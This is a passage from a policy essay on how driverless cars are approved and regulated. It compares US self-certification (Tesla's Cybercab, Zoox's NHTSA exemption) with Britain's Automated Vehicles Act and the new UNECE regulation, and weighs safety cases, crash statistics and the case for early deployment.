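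Waymo's record shows why the choice of test matters. The fleet passes the test of average safety, and it seems to pass the test for vulnerable groups. Its pedestrian figures are low, and an earlier Waymo release shows 7 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 46, and 6 with motorcyclists where they would have had 31. But the fleet kept driving past school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after recalls for both, so it failed the test that limits behaviour serious enough to justify a recall.

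Using several limits is better, mainly because the average responds so slowly to a specific fault. NHTSA already works partly this way. According to Koopman and Widen, it has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall safety when deciding whether a particular defect needs a recall. The delay argument is a weak objection to restricting cars near school buses for a few weeks while engineers work on a repair, though it still has force where a limit would keep a much safer fleet off the road entirely.

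### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

A company that writes a safety case usually wants to deploy the system, so it has a reason to look for supporting evidence and ignore problems. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes this criticism in a 2020 white paper on the limits of safety assurance. As Favarò and colleagues summarise it, she warns that companies may write safety cases after the fact and include only favourable information. She also criticises the tree diagrams that many safety cases use, because they present each claim as if it were independent of the others. The dirty pane of glass would be easy to miss in such a diagram, since each rain monitor could have its own box with good test results.

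The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. In his 2009 Nimrod Review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. Loba and colleagues cite the review as an example of the harm done when people build an argument around the evidence they already have. Cruise's managers reasoned similarly when they cited their cars' overall record as grounds for keeping them on the road.

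One remedy is to require writers to argue against their own case. Waymo's template has columns for each argument's limitations and counter-arguments. This is better than a diagram with no place to record doubts, but the counter-argument column records why Waymo rejected the alternatives, so each entry ends by supporting the company's choice. A true defeater would specify what observation would prove the claim wrong, as in the example of the shared pane of glass. Chen and colleagues, who favour defeaters, acknowledge that they are still difficult to handle in practice and that confirmation bias remains a problem.

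Leveson's criticism applies more strongly to the method Yu and colleagues propose. It starts with a hazard analysis, which looks for danger, but in the final steps the writer searches the system's documentation for evidence to support each of the lowest-level claims. No step requires the writer to look for evidence against those claims.

Independent review is the other main remedy. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias, but they all work for the company. Outside review is not a complete remedy either. The Nimrod Review criticised QinetiQ, the Nimrod project's independent adviser, for failing to check the work properly.

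A review is more convincing if it sometimes stops a release. Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked entire deployments at Waymo and restricted active ones. That is good evidence that the company does not approve everything, though Waymo has not published what the events were or how often they have led to a block or restriction.

A regulator could also measure how well reviewers find mistakes by planting deliberate flaws in a copy of a safety case. Suppose it plants 20, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 30 real flaws. They caught 60% of the planted flaws, so if the real ones were equally hard to find, the original contained about 50, and about 20 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because real flaws that the company's own engineers have already missed are probably harder to find than planted ones.

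## US self-certification: the Tesla Cybercab and the Zoox exemption

No federal agency in the United States has to review a safety case before a driverless car carries passengers. Federal law regulates how makers build vehicles, and most of its rules are written for vehicles with a human driver. Two companies have had to address those rules because they built robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA granted Amazon's Zoox an exemption in July 2026. Tesla declared that its two-seat Cybercab met every applicable rule, and began commercial rides in Austin on 3 September. NHTSA opened an examination of that declaration the same day and announced it the next day.

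### What a maker certifies

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards set minimum requirements for brakes, lights, mirrors, airbags and other equipment. A maker certifies that its vehicle complies and starts selling it, without asking for approval. NHTSA can later buy one of the cars, test it, and require a recall if it fails.

There is a good case for this system. New models don't have to wait for a regulator's approval, and the maker stays responsible for its own claim because it can't use an official certificate to deflect blame. The system also works reasonably well for brakes, because the standard describes a test that anyone can repeat to check whether the car stops within a set distance. A maker that certifies falsely therefore runs a real risk of being caught.

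No federal standard covers how well a vehicle drives itself. A company that installs driving software in an ordinary SUV certifies the brakes and airbags like any other carmaker, but doesn't have to certify that the software can recognise a pedestrian. Waymo put its cars on the road this way, with their steering wheels still in place. NHTSA's other powers don't ensure that a vehicle's driving ability is checked before deployment.

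| Federal tool | When it applies | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Before sale | Whether equipment meets the written standards |
| Exemption | Before deployment, if a vehicle does not meet a standard | Whether the vehicle is as safe overall as one that does |
| Standing General Order | After a crash | What happened in that crash |
| Defect investigation | After incidents or a complaint | Whether a fault poses an unreasonable risk |
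| Recall | Once the maker or NHTSA has identified a defect or a breach of a standard | The fault and its remedy |

The IIHS researchers used federal crash reports filed under the Standing General Order of 2021. The order requires companies to report crashes in which, for example, someone dies, an airbag deploys or the car hits a pedestrian.

Defect investigations are the closest thing to a federal test of how these cars drive, because NHTSA can treat bad driving by the software as a defect. Anyone can ask for an investigation. In September 2026 a member of the public sent the agency three videos and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. This process is a useful check, but it starts only after someone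 has seen worrying driving on the road.

### How Zoox got its exemption

*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Zoox, which asked for permission, with Tesla, which declared itself compliant. This is accurate for 2026, but Zoox also began by self-certifying.

In July 2022 Zoox announced that it had certified that its vehicle, a carriage with two facing rows of seats that can travel in either direction, met federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Certification* (2025) calls the company "an outlier in the industry" for doing this when an exemption was available. The agency sent Zoox a legal order to explain itself that September, then opened an audit in March 2023 and inspected two vehicles. In December 2024 it gave the company a report listing several apparent breaches of the standards. Zoox then applied for an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles,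 which NHTSA granted in August 2025. Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicle met all the standards, and it couldn't charge for rides.

Zoox needed a second exemption to charge fares, under a different part of the law (Part 555). A maker can qualify on any of four grounds, and the exemption must also be in the public interest. Zoox relied on equal safety, so it had to show that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met all the standards. NHTSA (2026) agreed and waived parts of eight standards, which cover windscreen defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection.

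Much of this is a comparison of equipment. Wipers let a driver see through the windscreen, so a vehicle with no driver loses little safety without them. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, distinguished the equipment from the driving when he explained the decision to Reuters. He said that Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system "will operate appropriately" (Reuters, carried by Carrier Management, 2026). That same month, Zoox had recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke.

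NHTSA dealt with the driving through conditions. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years, may not sell any to the public, and must publish maps of where they run. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists others:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight.
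- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software releases and report lane departures, traffic citations and similar events every month.
- NHTSA can change or withdraw its authorisation, and can order every vehicle to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

These terms are sensible for a driving system whose ability nobody has established. Oddly, Zoox accepted them because its vehicle lacks equipment such as a brake pedal. If the company had put the same software in a car with a pedal and a steering wheel, it would have needed no exemption, and NHTSA would have had none to attach conditions to.

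### What NHTSA is asking Tesla

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines "the process and technical data" behind Tesla's certification. In particular, the agency wants to know to what extent Tesla certified the Cybercab by deciding that some standards don't apply to it.

A week after the launch, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests that it had to answer under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reports penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. The order also quotes the law that forbids a manufacturer to issue a certificate if, with reasonable care, it would have had reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading. Tesla therefore has to defend both its conclusion that the Cybercab complies and the care it took in reaching that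 conclusion.

The brake standard is probably the hardest for Tesla to meet, because it requires service brakes to "be activated by means of a foot control" and the Cybercab has no brake pedal. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that NHTSA also asked about mirrors and about turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla did, removing them afterwards could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

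Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant for a car that does all the driving. The argument has some merit, since a foot control is useless in a car that no human drives, but the legal case looks weak. In 2016 NHTSA told Google's self-driving project that software could count as a car's driver, but that the agency could not remove the foot-control requirement through interpretation. NHTSA's exemption for Zoox covers parts of the same brake and mirror standards, which would have been unnecessary if those standards did not apply to driverless vehicles. If a manufacturer could decide for itself that a standard doesn't apply, the cap of 2,500 vehicles and all of Zoox's conditions would become voluntary.

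Tesla's original deadline was 30 September. It asked for eight more weeks, got until 30 October, and answered. Rivers reports that the public version of its answer is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA has not published a finding, so in December 2026 the certification still stands. Zoox's inspection report came 27 months after its Special Order, and at that pace Tesla's report would arrive in December 2028.

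Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) reports that Tesla wants to start selling Cybercabs to the public before the end of 2026. Public sales call for more caution than a company-run fleet, partly because a private owner might neglect a dirty camera that a robotaxi company would clean every night. Zoox stressed in its 2025 exemption request that it would keep its vehicles under its own control at all times.

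If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab violates the standards, Tesla could hardly add brake pedals to cars already on the road, so it would more likely seek an exemption. Until July 2026, a commercial exemption could not cover vehicles built before it took effect, but NHTSA changed that in the same package of measures as the Zoox decision. Tesla could therefore probably get an exemption that covers its first 1,000 cars. The annual cap on exempt vehicles would be a much bigger problem, because Tesla plans a national rollout.

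### What the states control

Broadly, the federal government regulates vehicle design and equipment, while the states license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic law and decide who is liable for a crash. Where a federal safety standard exists, a state may not set a different one for the same aspect of performance. Since no federal standard covers driving ability, the states have been free to impose their own tests.

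California uses this freedom the most. A company needs one DMV permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy, and it needs separate permission from the CPUC to charge passengers. Even with the federal exemption, Zoox still needed deployment permits from both agencies before it could charge for rides in San Francisco, so it planned to start paid rides in Las Vegas (Alvarez, 2026, *Zoox is cleared to charge for the robotaxi rides*).

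California's 2026 rules, which require test mileage and a safety case, come closer to a driving test than anything in federal law, but they aren't a general test of competence. The required mileage is far too low to reveal rare dangers, and the DMV judges the safety case mainly on evidence the company gathered. The permits have been more useful for enforcement, because the state can restrict or withdraw them. California suspended Cruise's permits after the dragging and barred Waymo from freeways without having to prove that either company's cars had a defect under federal law.

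Texas is less strict. In 2026 it began requiring a state authorisation for commercial driverless services, but a company obtains one largely by attesting that its vehicles can obey traffic law and comply with federal standards. NHTSA is examining whether the Cybercab meets those federal standards.

Under this patchwork of state rules, a company may have to file different paperwork with different regulators for the same software, and a pedestrian in Austin gets less protection than one in San Francisco. But the states' experiments are also the main source of practical knowledge about what a permit for a driverless car should require.

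### Rules and bills in progress

NHTSA had begun eight rulemakings in a year to adapt its standards to cars without drivers, including one that would drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The existing standards stay in force until the agency finishes. The proposal implies that NHTSA thinks the brake-pedal requirement currently applies, though Tesla might reasonably complain about being held to a rule the agency wants to abolish.

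The order of these changes matters. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that once the standards have changed, individual exemptions may no longer be necessary. But Zoox's reporting duties and NHTSA's power to halt its fleet are conditions of its exemption. If the pedal rule changes first, a new robotaxi without manual controls could enter service with no such conditions, just as a converted SUV can now.

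A federal standard for driving behavior is further off. Morrison expects the first ones by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million research consortium to help write them, but three years from July 2026 is after that date. The standards are difficult to write because the law requires them to be objective. It is easy to set an objective limit on stopping distance, but harder to define objectively whether a car used appropriate caution near a school, which is what NHTSA asked about Santa Monica.

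NHTSA says that this work will lead to a single national standard and end the patchwork of state rules. That would help companies, but under the rule on conflicting standards it could also displace state requirements. A narrow federal test, such as one for emergency braking, might leave California's safety case requirement in place, but a broad standard for driving competence could override it even if the federal standard were less strict.

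Congress has considered requiring safety cases. A draft House transport bill of May 2026, the BUILD 250 Act, would require makers of driverless commercial vehicles to document that their vehicles are at least as safe as comparable ones with human drivers. According to Baker Donelson, the document would cover the vehicle's hardware, operating limits, pedestrian detection, testing, cybersecurity and safety management system. An earlier House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require a safety case for driverless cars, raise the exemption cap from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000 and restrict state regulation. Baker Donelson considers the effort in Congress stalled. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

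Requiring makers to write a safety case would be the largest improvement available, provided that NHTSA staff read the safety cases and can reject them. If makers only had to keep a safety case on file, the requirement would be another form of self-certification.

### What is public about Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, using Model Y cars with an employee on board to monitor the software. It first carried passengers without an employee on board in January 2026. By the time the Cybercab joined the service in September, it also covered five other cities in Texas and Florida, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026).

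The best-known estimate of the fleet's safety is nearly a year old. By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin to the federal government, and the news site Electrek estimated that the fleet had driven roughly 800,000 miles, which gives about 17.5 crashes per million miles. That is about 14 times the IIHS researchers' figure of 1.28 for Waymo, but it may not mean that Tesla crashes 14 times as often.

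That comparison is invalid because the Waymo figure leaves out minor bumps, and only 22% of the crashes the IIHS reviewed were serious enough to count. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about three such crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, close to the human rate of 4.06. With only three crashes, the true rate could be from 0.8 to 11 per million miles, so the early record cannot show whether Tesla's robotaxis were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

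An employee who could intervene was also in the car for almost all of those miles. Supervision probably prevented some crashes, and if so, the software alone would have had a worse record. But a monitor without a full set of controls may have prevented very few. Outsiders could not check this, or apply the IIHS method to Tesla, because the company was then redacting its crash descriptions as confidential.

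Tesla's own safety claims concern a different product, its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software. In late 2025 Tesla said that owners using this software had about seven times fewer major collisions per mile than the average American driver. Even if accurate, that figure measures the software and an attentive owner together, and a Cybercab has no owner at the wheel to catch mistakes.

NHTSA is also investigating crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility involving cars using Tesla's supervised driving software, including one that killed a pedestrian. It is also examining dozens of incidents in which cars using the software ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. These incidents are weak evidence about crash rates, since millions of cars have the software, but they are relevant to the Cybercab if it uses similar cameras and networks. Another federal inquiry concerns Tesla's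 failure to report crashes promptly, which makes any comparison based on its reports less reliable.

A fair comparison would use unsupervised cars in the same city and months, and count only crashes above the same severity. Austin is a good place for one because Waymo already has a long record there. By the formula used earlier for deaths, Tesla would need about 920,000 driverless miles in Austin without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it beats the human rate of 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. A thousand cars driving as many miles a day as Waymo's would cover that distance in little more than a week. Tesla could easily settle the basic question by publishing its driverless mileage.

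### The case for deploying first

Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars are even slightly safer than human drivers, each year of delay in deploying them means more deaths, and if the cars improve by driving, delay also postpones that improvement.

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, turned this argument into a model. It compared a policy that admits driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves compared the policies across hundreds of possible futures, varying how fast the cars improved and were adopted. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all of these futures over about 15 years and in all of them over about 30 years, when the difference was sometimes more than half a million lives.

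A much simpler version shows where the numbers come from. The lives saved in year t are

D × a(t) × s(t)

where D is annual deaths without driverless cars, a is the share of miles that driverless cars drive, and s is how much safer they are. Suppose the cars start out 10% safer and improve by eight percentage points a year until they reach 90%, while their share of driving grows by two points a year. Over 20 years they save about 137,000 lives. If the government instead waits ten years and admits them at 90%, with the same growth from then on, they save about 40,000.

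Only about 26,000 of that 97,000 difference comes from the first ten years. The rest comes from the second decade, when cars are almost equally safe under both policies but there are many more of them under the early one. So the result depends heavily on the assumption that launching ten years later also delays growth by ten years. A company that spent the decade testing and building factories might catch up much faster.

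The model also assumes that bad crashes don't turn the public against the technology. In the simple version, if a scandal closes the industry after three years and it restarts in year 14 with cars that are 90% safer, the early policy saves only about 21,000 lives, roughly half as many as waiting would have. Kalra and Groves recognised this danger, and Cruise's suspension shows that it is plausible, although Waymo kept operating and growing afterwards.

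I am most wary of the assumption that the cars are 10% safer on the day they launch. Nobody could verify that from death counts, because detecting a 10% difference takes enough driving to expect about 400 deaths. That is nearly 37 billion miles at the American rate, and Waymo's present fleet would need well over a century to drive that far. A regulator applying RAND's threshold would have to rely on injury data, simulation and the company's own claims.

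A better argument for early deployment, which doesn't need the threshold, is that a small fleet exposes a bad driver quickly and with limited harm. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, two million miles produce about 7.5 injury crashes. A fleet twice as dangerous would have about 15, and a fleet as safe as people would have at least that many only about one time in a hundred. One hundred robotaxis, each driving as much as a Waymo, would cover two million miles in around five months. If they were twice as dangerous as human drivers, finding out would involve seven or eight extra injury crashes, which can look like a small harm next to tens of thousands of road deaths a year.

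### Who bears the risk

The people in those seven or eight crashes might object that self-certification makes the public bear the risk before anyone has evidence about its size. The company earns the fares, but the risk also falls on cyclists near the robotaxi who, unlike its passengers, never agreed to it. Ethics committees would not accept a drug trial that exposed people to an unmeasured risk without their consent.

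Supporters of early deployment can answer that the public never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, and that we let 16-year-olds learn on public streets because there is no other way for them to become experienced drivers. Keeping robotaxis off the road also affects who gets hurt, though the victims of human drivers are harder to connect to that decision. Supporters can add that makers have strong reasons to be careful even without a permit requirement, since General Motors lost more on Cruise than any fine could have cost it.

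But the comparison with learners is flawed, because a learner has to pass a driving test before driving alone, and because a software fault is in every robotaxi rather than in one driver. Those who want evidence first can also point out that simulation, closed tracks and trained safety drivers can provide much of it without exposing the public in the same way. Waymo's reply, that nothing replaces driving with nobody at the wheel, supports a gradual start after those other tests, which is roughly what California requires.

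The supporters' best argument is that a small fleet is a quick and cheap experiment. That argument holds only if the fleet stays small until the results are in, somebody outside the company sees them, and a regulator can stop the cars if they are bad. Zoox's exemption meets much of this standard because it caps the fleet, requires monthly reports and allows an order to halt every vehicle. Tesla's certification comes with no cap or monthly reports, and the company hopes to be selling the cars to the public before NHTSA has finished examining whether they are legal.

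## Approval before deployment: British law and the UN regulation

Tesla needed nobody's approval to put passengers in the Cybercab, but British law and a new United Nations regulation require a company to first convince an authority that its driverless car is safe. Both build on type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone can sell or use it. Carmakers in Europe and Japan have long needed this approval for equipment such as brakes and lights. The new rules extend it to how the car drives.

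### A driverless taxi in Leeds

Once Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is fully in force, a company that wants to run driverless taxis will get type approval for the car and then ask the Secretary of State for Transport to authorise it as self-driving.

The car has to pass a "self-driving test", which requires that it can travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or watches the road in case they need to intervene. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The minister judges both for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for city streets in rain but fail for moorland roads in snow. The authorisation lists the places and circumstances for which the car passed, which makes these operating limits legally binding.

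When deciding what is acceptable, the minister must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles, which Parliament has to approve. The Act sets two aims for the Statement: authorised cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads should be safer with the cars than without them.

The authorisation must name a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for making sure the car continues to pass the test. A licensed operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during journeys. Both must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. Dividing responsibility this way could lead to disputes. Under these rules, the remote agent who answered "No" in the Austin school bus incident would have worked for the operator, while the other company would have been responsible for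 the software that accepted the answer. There would be fewer grounds for dispute if one company did both jobs, as Waymo does.

The taxi service also needs a permit, which replaces ordinary taxi licensing and requires the consent of the local licensing authority.

Once the taxis are running, the government must monitor how authorised cars perform and publish a report every year. It can also suspend an authorisation if the car breaks a traffic law, no longer passes the test or fails to meet a condition. It can do so on suspicion, while it investigates. Under this law, a minister could have suspended Waymo's cars after the first one drove illegally into a closed lane. But every large fleet will break some traffic laws, so the minister will nearly always have grounds for a suspension. The Act gives little guidance on how many infractions justify one.

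The Act also creates incident inspectors, whose job resembles the NTSB's. They look for causes and may not assign blame. They can investigate an incident that only had the potential to hurt someone, such as a car passing a stopped school bus. The Act leaves publication of their reports to later regulations. Officials commit an offence if they pass on what they learn from companies, unless regulations or another law allow it. British regulators could therefore know far more about a fleet than NHTSA does, while the public could know less than Waymo already publishes.

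### Who answers for bad driving

The Act distinguishes cars that have a person ready to take over from cars that don't. Someone who sits at the controls while an authorised system drives is the "user-in-charge", and commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. This protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and they don't in the time allowed. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls or the person's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge can still be guilty of an offence.

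This arrangement is fairer than the one in Tempe, where the law held Uber's operator responsible for supervising a car that rarely needed her to intervene. It still relies on people responding to a request after a long period of inattention, though the Act requires the car to cope safely if they don't.

The Leeds taxi has no user-in-charge, and the passenger is not responsible for the driving. If the taxi does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the law treats the car as having committed a traffic infraction, and the authorised company is responsible for it. The government can order the company to prevent similar infractions, make it compensate people who suffered loss or inconvenience, or fine it. Regulations will set the maximum fine and may tie it to turnover. A maximum tied to turnover could be much larger than the roughly $2.1 million Cruise paid in total.

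Nobody goes to prison for a driverless taxi's bad driving, even if it kills someone. But anyone who runs a car with no driver and without the necessary authorisation and licensed oversight can be imprisoned for up to two years, or for life if the car causes a death.

### False and withheld information

The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold such information when a regulation or formal notice requires it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

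A company can't be sent to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. Regulations can require a company to nominate a person who is responsible for the information it provides. If the company breaks the law, that person is also guilty unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

These provisions fit the Cruise case well, because prosecutors would not have had to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. Cruise would have had to prove its diligence, which would have been hard because the lawyer who approved the first report knew about the dragging. The 14-year offence would not have covered the woman's injuries, since Cruise withheld the information after she was hurt, but it could have applied if a second car had dragged someone during the three weeks the fleet stayed on the road.

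The duty of candour has a gap, though, because a company that stays silent commits an offence only if it is required to speak. Cruise's plan to play a video and wait for questions might have been legal in Britain unless it left officials with a misleading account. What companies must disclose therefore depends largely on reporting rules that the government has yet to make.

### What is in force in December 2026

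Most of this system doesn't operate yet. The part of the Act on passenger permits came into force on 15 May 2026, except for its civil penalties and some procedural provisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027.

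The government cannot authorise any car until the Statement of Safety Principles takes effect. It published a draft on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. The minister said in a statement to Parliament that the final version will go before it in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*).

Companies can meanwhile apply for permits to run pilot services, with or without a safety driver. Neither the candour offences nor the civil penalties for breaking permit conditions yet apply to these pilots. Pilots need these sanctions more than later deployments do, because regulators have less evidence about a company's cars at that stage and depend more on its honesty.

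So far the gap has had little practical effect, because London's first service doesn't use the new permits. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car who stays legally responsible throughout. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Transport for London (TfL) licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. At that time, no operator had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process in London. The service began with 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*). The rides still had drivers at the start of November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*).

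The government had promised London robotaxis by spring 2026. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL had caused the delay by not producing guidelines for the companies. Kersley found that the delay also involved disputes within TfL and the limits of the technology. The government cannot issue a permit for London without TfL's consent. TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide but has not given a date, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee wants TfL to issue the permits itself and to be able to limit the size of fleets.

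The committee is also unconvinced that safety results from American cities will hold on London's roads, and its doubt is reasonable. Waymo's injury rate was similar in all five American areas, which suggests that its driving carries over between cities, but none of them has London's street layout or left-hand traffic.

### What the UN regulation requires

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe runs a forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026, the forum voted for the first international regulation on driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The maker must show that its system is free from unreasonable risk. The regulation's general standard is again a competent and careful human driver.

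An authority examines four things before or after approval, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper on the draft principles:

- the maker's safety case
- the maker's safety management system
- the methods the maker used in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads
- the maker's monitoring and reporting of how the system performs in service

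The four checks can apply to the invented robotaxi with two rain monitors behind one dirty pane of glass. A reviewer reading the safety case might ask why the company assumed that the monitors fail independently. An auditor of the safety management system would ask who looks for shared causes of failure and what happens when they find one. Track tests with artificial rain could check the simulator's results, and a road test could show whether the car finds somewhere safe to stop. If all of these missed the dirty glass, in-service reports might still reveal it, provided the company compares its logs with an outside record of the weather.

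Existing vehicle rules also have to change, as in the United States. By June 2026, expert groups had drafted 92 amendments to adapt 88 UN regulations to driverless vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### When it takes effect, and where

After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation's text on 30 July, under a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules. The regulation will count as adopted and take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

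There is no list yet of the countries that will apply the UN regulation. It will bind every country in the agreement except any that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it from the date it enters into force. Britain looks likely to apply it, since the Department for Transport favours alignment and wrote its draft principles to match.

Countries that apply the UN regulation will recognise one another's approvals, so a maker won't have to repeat the whole process in each country. That saves money, but a country may rely on a reviewer it didn't choose, and makers could take their cars to the most lenient authority. Britain's separate authorisation is a partial safeguard, because the minister still has to decide whether the car can drive safely and legally on British roads.

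The European Union has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They also require an audit of the maker's safety management and reports on vehicles in service. Originally, they covered only up to 1,500 cars of one type a year. A production cap limits the harm from a mistaken approval, much as Zoox's exemption does.

China, like the United States, is not part of the 1958 agreement. Both helped lead work on a parallel global technical regulation, which the forum adopted at the same session, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Governments must write that regulation into national law before it binds anyone, and the United States could do so without giving up self-certification. China has used government approval at home. In a pilot programme that began in 2023, ministries select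 makers and models and restrict the cars to approved roads.

### What each law makes explicit

| Requirement | Automated Vehicles Act | UN regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before use | Yes, the car must pass the self-driving test | Yes, a safety case and test evidence |
| Independent review | Yes, by the government | Yes, by an approval authority |
| Reporting of near misses | No, but regulations may require it and inspectors may investigate them | Requires reporting from service; near misses count only if the reporting categories include them |
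| Control of updates | No, but conditions of authorisation may cover them | Through the maker's safety management and a separate UN regulation on software updates |
| Power to suspend | Yes, including on suspicion | An authority can withdraw approval, but national law governs cars already on the road |
| Named responsible body | Yes, the authorised company and the licensed operator | Yes, the maker that holds the approval |

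The two laws work best together because the UN regulation is more specific about the evidence a maker must produce, while the British Act is much stronger on what happens when a company breaks the rules. Both are weakest on near misses and updates, the two things that mattered most in Waymo's school bus violations.

### Does it help to examine the company?

Supporters of approval say that it examines the organisation as well as the vehicle, and their best example is Uber. An inspection of Uber's car would have found working sensors and brakes, but an audit of the company would have found that it had no safety division or safety plan. American self-certification does not cover safety divisions or safety plans.

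The audit of Waymo's remote assistance programme showed that audits have limits. Audits are more useful if auditors sample what people did, for example by asking for the last 20 safety concerns employees raised and checking what the company did about each.

One objection is that authorities lack the expertise to judge driving software, since the people who understand it best mostly work for the companies. An authority that can't follow a safety case may check only that every section is there. Its approval could then do harm, because the company and the public would treat it as proof of safety.

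The Act partly answers this objection. The government can demand documents, question staff and get a warrant to search a company's premises. It can also charge companies fees to cover the cost of regulating them. Those fees could pay for specialists, although the government has chosen not to charge for permits for now, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. A regulator also doesn't need as much expertise as a company's engineers to ask why two monitors share a pane of glass. The objection is still serious, and nobody can yet say whether British officials will do the job well, because they have not authorised any cars.

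### How careful is a careful driver?

Critics also call the British standard vague. In workshops that the Department for Transport commissioned, members of the public often found "careful and competent" ambiguous, though they accepted it more readily once they understood it meant better than average. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it. Some respondents thought it too low for machines that never get tired or drunk.

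To define a careful and competent driver, the department describes how one behaves. Its draft has ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding safely to the emergency services. Driving examiners have already helped adapt their own assessment framework for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority, which faces the same problem with lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

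This standard is specific enough for an examiner to judge whether 17 mph was too fast past a Santa Monica school at drop-off time, which crash rates cannot show. The draft also says that cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, which addresses Koopman and Widen's worry about averages. It says that comparisons with human drivers should use similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's published benchmark would meet neither requirement.

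A behavioural test has the weakness of assuming, as human driving tests do, that good driving during the test will carry over to new situations. That is probably true of a person who drives well for 40 minutes, because they have shown general skills, but software may drive perfectly for the examiner and then fail to recognise a worker in yellow. In the earlier example of hazards that turn up once every 100,000 miles, an examiner who rode along for 1,000 miles would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. The department expects that if individual cars behave carefully, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers, but good behaviour in ordinary traffic is only weak evidence of that.

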